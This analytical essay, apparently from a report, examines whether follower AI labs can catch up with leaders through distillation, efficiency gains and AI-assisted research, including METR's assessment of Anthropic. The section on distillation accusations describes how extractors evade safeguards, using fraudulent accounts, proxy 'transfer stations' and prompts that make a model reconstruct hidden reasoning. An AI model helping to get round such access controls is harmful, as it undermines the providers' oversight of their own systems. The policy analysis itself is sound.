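DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, an experiment that shows what distillation can do under good conditions. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
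| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest did well on MATH but very badly on the other two. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The smallest model scored only about nine points higher.

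Epoch AI says that DeepSeek gave the students R1's full probabilities, which an outsider couldn't normally get, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on R1's written answers. The results are therefore a fair guide to what an outsider could do with the same text. They don't show that a company can get near R1 for $40,000, because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the students, which it did on 18 trillion tokens as part of Qwen2.5. At six operations per parameter per token, the 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3. Copying R1 therefore reduced the reinforcement learning that this student needed, but not the pre-training.

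The smaller students do suggest that distillation saves pre-training compute, but the amount depends on the test. Epoch AI compared distilled models with ordinary ones that get the same scores. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. These savings differ so much that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

Evidence from wider sets of tests is thin, and Epoch AI relies on two examples. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while using about a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving can't all be due to distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56%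 of the time. The two examples measure different savings, in data and in parameters, and people's preferences in short chats can fail to reflect large differences in ability. Still, both examples are consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills.

Distillation has limits, though. Small models can't store all of a large teacher's knowledge, and OpenAI's mini models are noticeably worse at tasks that depend on recalling facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, because developers tend to collect data on the skills benchmarks test.

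A student model also can't learn everything from its teacher's examples. In a long task, such as fixing a large program, it will eventually make a mistake that the teacher wouldn't have made. The examples don't cover the situation that follows, so one error can lead to more. Reinforcement learning helps because the student practises recovering from its own mistakes. Lambert argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training runs. A stronger model can save the follower some of that work by writing the tasks and grading the attempts, but the student must still make the attempts on the follower's chips.

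### Accusations and replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms restrict using Claude to train competing models. That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, as Lawfare notes. In June, Anthropic told lawmakers that people linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts in what it called the largest known attack of this kind. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates that campaign from April 22 to June 5.

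Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model, and that when a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. If that is right, a follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as customers can use it.

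The US government went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six accused companies' strategy. It says the companies saved significant time and money by distilling, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory alleges that Moonshot took data from 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The Next Web adds that Z.ai allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

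China's government rejects the charges. The state newspaper *Global Times* reports that the commerce ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Beijing had already made a similar accusation against US AI companies in July (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). AsiaOne reports that at private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no firm commitments.

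Chinese companies probably distilled American models. Anthropic's account is detailed, several companies reported similar traffic, and some Chinese researchers have written in their papers that they used American models' outputs. How much this improved the Chinese models is less clear, because logs record only what a company requested. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the data, which only the accused companies could do.

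Other clues are weak. Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and some of the results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. But the web is now full of text written by AI models, so a model can pick up another model's habits just by training on web pages. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data, which is another reason to be careful with this evidence.

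Opinions on the importance of distillation tend to follow people's interests. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic, which campaigns for chip export controls, argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distillation and so doesn't show that the controls have failed. When US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 for Kimi K3, outside researchers objected that there was little evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). An industry analyst quoted by Osmonbekov credited Chinese companies' more efficient attention methods, which anyone can check because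 DeepSeek has published them.

These explanations are compatible. DeepSeek's engineering clearly made its models cheaper to train and run, and distillation could still have improved their reasoning and coding. The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy is harder to believe. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million on research compute, and a company that relied mainly on copied answers would have little use for most of it.

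### Can the leaders stop it?

Anthropic has built software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of similar prompts from accounts that seem to be working together. It shares what it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers, checks some kinds of account more strictly, and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. Developers can also hide their models' reasoning. Distillers have responded by asking a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

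The American agencies suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, without telling them. This could spoil a distiller's training data, but The Next Web points out that customers the software wrongly flagged would also get worse answers and wouldn't know why.

Distillers are hard to tell apart from ordinary customers. Uren describes a grey market that sells access to American models to students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China, often for 70% to 90% less than the official price. Its "transfer stations" pass on requests while hiding where they came from. Some intermediaries make fake identity documents or recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Some operators also sell logs of customers' questions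 and the models' answers to Chinese developers, who can then distil a model without sending it any requests.

Uren concludes that only extreme measures would work, such as the short-lived export controls that cut off nearly everyone's access to Fable 5. This may be too pessimistic, since detection can still raise a distiller's costs and limit how much data it gets. But if a few billion tokens are enough to teach a useful skill, the leaders would have to block nearly all the traffic to prevent that.

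### Can copying make up for a tenfold shortage of compute?

Epoch AI thinks a follower probably can't overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to invent better methods faster than the leaders. It also doubts that spillovers can make up the difference, especially since leaders benefit from them too. Distillation seems most promising to Epoch AI because it helps the weaker company much more than the stronger one, but it probably reduces the compute needed several-fold rather than tenfold. Epoch AI describes its evidence as limited and acknowledges that it could be wrong.

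There is a good case against this judgement. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs, so a follower that knew exactly what to do could repeat the results with a tenth of the budget, even without distillation. The follower could also choose which results to repeat. OpenAI probably spent most of its final-run money on GPT-4.5, then withdrew it from its service for developers within five months. Reasoning models had turned out to be more useful, and o1 was probably built on the much cheaper GPT-4o. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost between $22 million and $112 million, which MiniMax could have paid from one year's research compute budget.

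The savings may also multiply. If distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of three, and knowing what works reduced it by another factor of three, together they would reduce it ninefold. Epoch AI judges each route mostly on its own, and finding that no single route reduces compute tenfold doesn't rule out that several together could. But the routes overlap, since a company that learns a skill from Claude's outputs has less need to know how Anthropic taught it.

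Epoch AI estimates that R1, the follower, took about 4 × 10^24 operations in all, and makes a "speculative" guess of ten times as many for o1, the leader. Nearly all of that difference comes from their base models, V3 and GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's training compute was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the gap was only about two and a half times. V3 also took little compute to train mainly because of its design, which DeepSeek worked out partly for itself, so only some of the saving came from copying.

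The spending figures are the main problem for the case against Epoch AI. Z.ai spent about seven dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs, which it wouldn't have done if followers knew exactly what to do. Followers seem to learn what the leader achieved and roughly how, but they still have to find many of the details themselves, much as the academics did with AlphaFold 2. GPT-4o was also no longer at the frontier by the time most followers could match it.

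Epoch AI asks whether companies with less compute can compete at the frontier. Even if they can't, copying could shorten the leader's lead a lot. In the previous section's example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fifth of its staff would be about 21 months behind if it copied nothing. If copying let it make the same progress with a third of the compute, the same formula would put it about 16 months behind. If copying also saved two thirds of the researchers' work, the lag would fall to nine months. To cut the lag to the three to seven months that recent estimates give for open-weight models, copying would have to make both staff and compute roughly four to five times as productive. That is close to the several-fold saving that Epoch AI considers plausible for compute, but it would have to apply to researchers' time as well.

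## Why does the gap persist when any given capability keeps getting cheaper?

Chips and training methods improve every year, so a given capability gets cheaper even for a company that never copies a rival's model. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains why small developers might not catch up with large ones even when costs fall this fast.

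### The access effect and the performance effect

In the paper's model, money buys operations and operations buy performance:

performance = f(operations), where operations = g(money)

Better chips improve g, and better algorithms improve f. Either improvement reduces the money a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the *access effect*. It also lets a developer that spends as much as before reach a higher level, which they call the *performance effect*. The same improvement that lets a small developer afford the old frontier level of performance therefore lets a large developer advance the frontier.

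The paper's example has a large investor that wants to advance the frontier, a "secondary actor" with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with "Capability X". The paper gives no amounts, so suppose they can spend $100 million, $10 million and $100,000 respectively on a training run. Suppose also that a model with Capability X would cost $600 million to train today, and that this cost falls sixfold each year.

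- After a year, the cost is $100 million and the large investor can train the model.
- About 15 months after that, the cost is $10 million and the secondary actor can train it too.
- The individual has to wait nearly four years longer than the large investor.

By the time the secondary actor has Capability X, the large investor's $100 million buys as much as $1 billion did when the large investor first reached that level. Both have advanced, but the large investor can still afford ten times as much as the secondary actor.

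If Capability X is dangerous, the large investor will usually encounter it first. It then has some time to warn others and build defences before more developers can train a similar model. Hacking ability seems to fit this pattern. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

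The extra time helps only if the leader notices the danger, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may become apparent only after release. A better model may not help with defence either. Even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous models may also be cheap to train from the start, particularly specialised ones in biology.

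The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others, keep many of their methods secret and sometimes design their own chips, all of which widen the gap, although published weights and copying narrow it.

### Will diminishing returns close the gap?

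The gap would also narrow if the leader ran out of useful improvements. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra compute has helped little with that task since.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that something similar will happen to language models. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls more and more slowly as compute grows, and it can't fall below a minimum because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the avoidable error. If a follower's avoidable error is 1, a leader with ten times the compute has an avoidable error of 0.7. After both increase their compute a hundredfold, their avoidable errors are 0.49 and 0.34, so the difference has halved. The paper concludes that even companies that increase their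 compute much faster than others will eventually have little advantage.

If efficiency rises sixfold a year and budgets stay constant, the follower in this example still reaches every level 15 months after the leader. The argument that those 15 months will matter less and less depends on what the small differences in loss mean in practice. In trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal.

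Broader measures don't yet show frontier progress slowing. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A four-month lag is therefore a gap of nearly twice as many points as it used to be.

Companies with more compute can also use more of it to run their models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the diminishing-returns argument to this use of compute, since letting a model work longer on a single task eventually brings smaller and smaller gains. But a company can use its extra chips to do more tasks instead. If two companies have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies at once.

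### How fast is efficiency rising?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pre-train a model of a given quality fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. This is the best-known estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found a similar rate. In December 2025, Ho and a different group of colleagues estimated a rate of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

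Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines models' capability scores with estimates of their training compute to work out how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. The calculation assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Ho acknowledges that this is false and that the true rate could therefore be much lower than the estimate.

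Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measured progress more directly. For each capability score, Scher found the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, then calculated how fast that minimum fell. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Neither summary is very reliable, because the results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. Scher's best guess was 20-fold.

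| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Scher's best guess, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher estimated how quickly an existing capability gets cheaper, which is what matters to a follower. Scher's rate already includes savings from distillation, so adding a further saving for copying counts some of it twice. The rate may also be too high. A critic pointed out that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use.

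### Do large developers gain more from better methods?

Some methods help more in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various innovations. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and combining them saved less than their separate results suggested.

The transformer was the exception. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A later change in the balance between model size and training data also helped more at large scale. The researchers estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They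 conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

This finding depends on a very long extrapolation. None of the experiments used more than about 10^18 operations, but the 88% refers to runs of around 10^23. The finding also explains the position of a university laboratory better than that of a company like DeepSeek. Transformers are public, and DeepSeek already trains them at a scale where their advantage over LSTMs is enormous. A leader would gain a new advantage of this kind only from a method that followers didn't know about or couldn't afford to use at the right scale.

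Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that if much of future progress depended on such methods, a company that couldn't increase its training compute would improve much more slowly. Davidson notes that the AI evaluator METR recently studied Anthropic's research and foresaw no bottleneck, which is some evidence against this.

Better data may favour smaller developers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest data did, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest. Anyone can download these datasets. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because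 a large model has the capacity to learn from almost anything useful.

They warn against concluding that the newer recipes mattered little. Much of the work on model design aims to keep large training runs from failing or becoming too slow, and tests on small models can't measure the value of that work. It mostly helps developers who can afford large runs.

Patel and Han's two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. This is much slower than most of the estimates in the table, but it leaves out post-training, synthetic data and everything companies keep secret.

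### Converting a compute gap into a lag

If a follower has the same methods as the leader but a fixed, smaller amount of training compute, it has to wait until better methods make up the difference:

lag in months = 12 × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

With a tenfold compute gap and efficiency rising sixfold a year, the lag is 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(6), or about 15 months. At the same rate, efficiency rises about 1.8-fold in four months, so a four-month lag corresponds to a 1.8-fold compute gap.

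| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag from a tenfold compute gap | Compute gap implied by a 4-month lag | Compute gap implied by a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 times | 15 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 times | 12 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 20 times | 9 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3.9 times | 10.9 times |

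How fast a follower catches up depends on the rate of efficiency gains at its own scale. As noted earlier, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pre-training methods alone improve efficiency 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, closing a tenfold gap would take between two and a half and nearly six years. Followers clearly don't take that long, so they must gain a lot from better data, post-training or copying.

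### Why are followers only a few months behind?

Recent estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind the frontier. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, that lag would imply a compute gap of only about 1.6 to 2.8 times. But in 2025 Anthropic spent 28 times as much on compute as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai.

Copying probably explains part of the mismatch. If distillation let a follower manage with a third of the compute, a tenfold gap in compute would cause a lag of about eight months instead of 15. Benchmarks may also make followers' lag look shorter than it is.

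Followers' compute grows too. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a follower's training runs grew at that rate, it would gain 15-fold a year from compute and efficiency together. It would reach the leader's old level in about ten months, even if the leader's runs grew just as fast and stayed ten times as large. Adding the threefold saving from distillation would cut the lag to about five months. Ordinary growth and moderate copying could therefore explain the measured lag, even if the follower had no unusual talent.

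Training runs also differ less in cost than companies' compute budgets do. Those budgets also cover experiments and serving customers, and the leaders have far more customers. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its best model, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (published by the technology blogger Willison, 2025). If that means $20 million to $40 million, it was roughly four to seven times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, came out a month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against Claude's 142.

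A four- to sevenfold gap is still larger than the 1.8-fold gap that a four-month lag implies. But it is much smaller than the budget gap between Anthropic and the followers, and we can't assume that a company with 20 times the money trains its models with 20 times the compute.

### Frontier models that need less compute

Anthropic's figures for 2026 also suggest that many people have overestimated the size of the leaders' training runs. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. California and New York both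 use 10^26 operations as a threshold in their frontier AI laws, so the laws could miss some of the most capable models if they relied on that number alone.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows that capabilities can rise without better pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, but on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 came mainly from reinforcement learning.

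Pre-training has since started to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Some of this could be measurement error, since OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it. Capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much as the loss.

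METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate that efficiency rises sixfold a year may therefore be out of date. If two years of that progress now takes one, efficiency rises 36-fold a year, and efficiency gains would make up for a tenfold compute gap in less than eight months. This is only a rough illustration, because METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

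### What does a follower need?

If a frontier model takes at most 10^26 operations, a well-funded follower can afford its final training run. A run of that size would cost about $225 million if chips ran at 25% of peak speed and cost $2 an hour. Z.ai spent about that much on research compute in a year, and DeepSeek reportedly raised more than 30 times as much in 2026. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $67 million.

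Working out what to do in that run costs much more than the run itself. Z.ai uses about seven times as much compute for other research as for final runs. At that ratio, a follower would need about $550 million in total for the smaller run and $1.8 billion for the larger one. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the final run needs less of it than outsiders thought.

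This makes secrecy more important. If the leader's methods became public, many companies could afford to use them. But the lags in the table apply only to a follower that already has those methods. A follower without them could use as many operations in training as the leader did and still end up with a worse model.

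## Who gains more when AI does part of the research?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the research into better methods. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reported a share of over 90% for September in its stock market filing.

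This makes headcount a poor measure of research labour. A company with 150 engineers and thousands of agents has much more labour than its engineers alone provide. It can add more by spending on compute instead of hiring, either running agents on its own chips or paying another company to run them.

Some people expect AI agents to widen the leaders' advantage, because leaders have stronger unreleased models and more chips to run them on. Others expect agents to help followers catch up, because followers can rent or download good ones to do the work of staff they lack. The size of either effect depends heavily on how much agents speed up research.

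### How much faster do researchers work?

Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings of "productivity gain", the most useful of which is "serial labour acceleration". A company's acceleration is four if its AI tools are just as useful to it as having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast. The share of work that agents do is a bad guide to acceleration, because agents could do 90% of a company's work without making the company anywhere near ten times as fast.

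Early experiments with tools that anyone could buy found modest gains at best. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had sped up their work by about 20%. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for developers from the original group and 4% for new recruits, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks best suited to AI.

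In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff, who knew that earlier beliefs about AI's effect had not matched measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's code. The company's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives:

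researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result hardly changes if coding and other work are poor substitutes. Researchers would then shift time from coding to other work as coding got faster, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding much more than eight times as fast. With the time saved, they would still be about 2.75 times as productive overall.

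The estimated speed-up depends more on the quality of the code than on the formula. Developers in METR's early trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa used a middle value of 1.83 to reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Allowing for AI helping less with important code then lowered the speed-up to only 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagreed with the analysis.

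Anthropic's filing later reported that code per engineer had reached 45 times its 2024 level in the third quarter of 2026. Kwa's simple formula would give a 6.7-fold speed-up from that, but 45 times as much code is even less likely to be 45 times as useful.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on models, compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the methods and results.

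METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic was therefore making about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two, at least on tasks with clear goals. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The difference may mean that Anthropic's older models scored lower than they should have, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

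METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but it wasn't sure of that figure and thought other factors had helped start the speed-up in late 2025. It didn't find that agents had replaced researchers. Agents couldn't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, though staff saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive for a company protecting a lead, and it suggests Anthropic thinks its competitors still have a lot to learn from it.

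There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement, since it took no payment and its result is close to Anthropic's private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below twofold in its public risk report in August. In a confidential version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

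A doubling of overall progress would mean that individual researchers had sped up much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.

- Some progress comes from larger training runs, which AI didn't speed up. Better methods must therefore be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
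- Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has grown, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four- to ninefold.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough total is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12-fold from internal models. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, since self-reports have been unreliable and METR (2026) found in a May review that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about risk. Cotra also assumes that research compute didn't grow faster than usual. If Cotra is right, Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people, and a follower with a few hundred staff would gain more from good agents than from hiring.

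Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimates rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which were rating work done by models like themselves, and they don't measure how much of the research progress came from AI.

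The same post proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, which would help show whether agents or experiments are driving the acceleration. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute?

Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the compute used for experiments is a different thing. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the main steps:

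1. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive.
2. They then have more ideas worth testing, so extra experiments become more valuable. If the price of compute doesn't rise as the company buys more, its best response is to increase research compute K-fold as well.
3. In Greenblatt's formula, progress rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%.
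4. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the credit and research compute 36%. Other causes account for the remaining 20%.

AI's share therefore drops below half, but research compute doesn't explain more than half either. The two are also hard to separate because, by Tadepalli's reasoning, the company would have bought the extra compute only because AI had made compute more useful.

Comments from Anthropic's staff support part of the argument. One employee told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

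The weak step is assuming that Anthropic could buy as much compute as it wanted at a constant price. Tadepalli acknowledges that the price probably rises, but calculates that it would have to go up about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to restore AI's share to 80%. Tadepalli also doubts that Anthropic was slow to move its chips to where they were most useful.

Anthropic's compute spending gives a reason to doubt the 36%. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But its spending had already been growing about 4x per year for years. Research compute could explain an acceleration only if it had grown faster than its old trend, and total compute spending didn't speed up much.

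Anthropic could have moved compute from customers to research, but Epoch AI estimates that research already took about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025. Even if Anthropic had stopped serving customers altogether, its research compute would have risen to only 1.7 times its trend level. With a tenfold gain in labour, the same formula would then give AI about 68% of the credit and research compute about 12%. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that METR's 80% is too high by less than Tadepalli thinks.

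Tadepalli's broader point still matters for followers. Suppose a follower gets agents that make its researchers ten times as productive but can't buy more compute for experiments. Under the formula, its research effort rises only about 3.5-fold. A leader that could increase both inputs tenfold would get the full tenfold gain.

### What happens when compute buys labour?

In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a fifth of its staff did research at about 15% of the leader's rate. Now suppose that equally good agents do all the research at both companies, and that each company uses the same share of its compute to run them. The follower has a tenth as many agents and can run a tenth as many experiments, so it does research at a tenth of the leader's rate, whatever its headcount.

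| Follower with a tenth of the leader's compute | Research rate with human labour | Research rate with AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Same staff as the leader | 35% | 10% |
| A fifth of the staff | 15% | 10% |
| A fiftieth of the staff | 4% | 10% |

AI labour raises a follower's research rate relative to the leader's if the follower is shorter of people than of chips, and lowers it if the follower is shorter of chips. Most of the best-known followers are shorter of chips. MiniMax, for example, had about a twenty-eighth of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025 but roughly a tenth of its staff. By this calculation, switching entirely to AI labour would cut its research rate from about 6% of Anthropic's to under 4%. A rich company with plenty of chips and a weak research team would gain the most, a description that fits Meta in 2025 better than DeepSeek.

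If agents duplicated each other's work, all these gaps would be smaller, but the pattern would be the same. Real companies are still far from replacing all their researchers. Agents now mostly add to what people can do, and if every company's researchers became ten times as productive, the followers' relative position wouldn't change.

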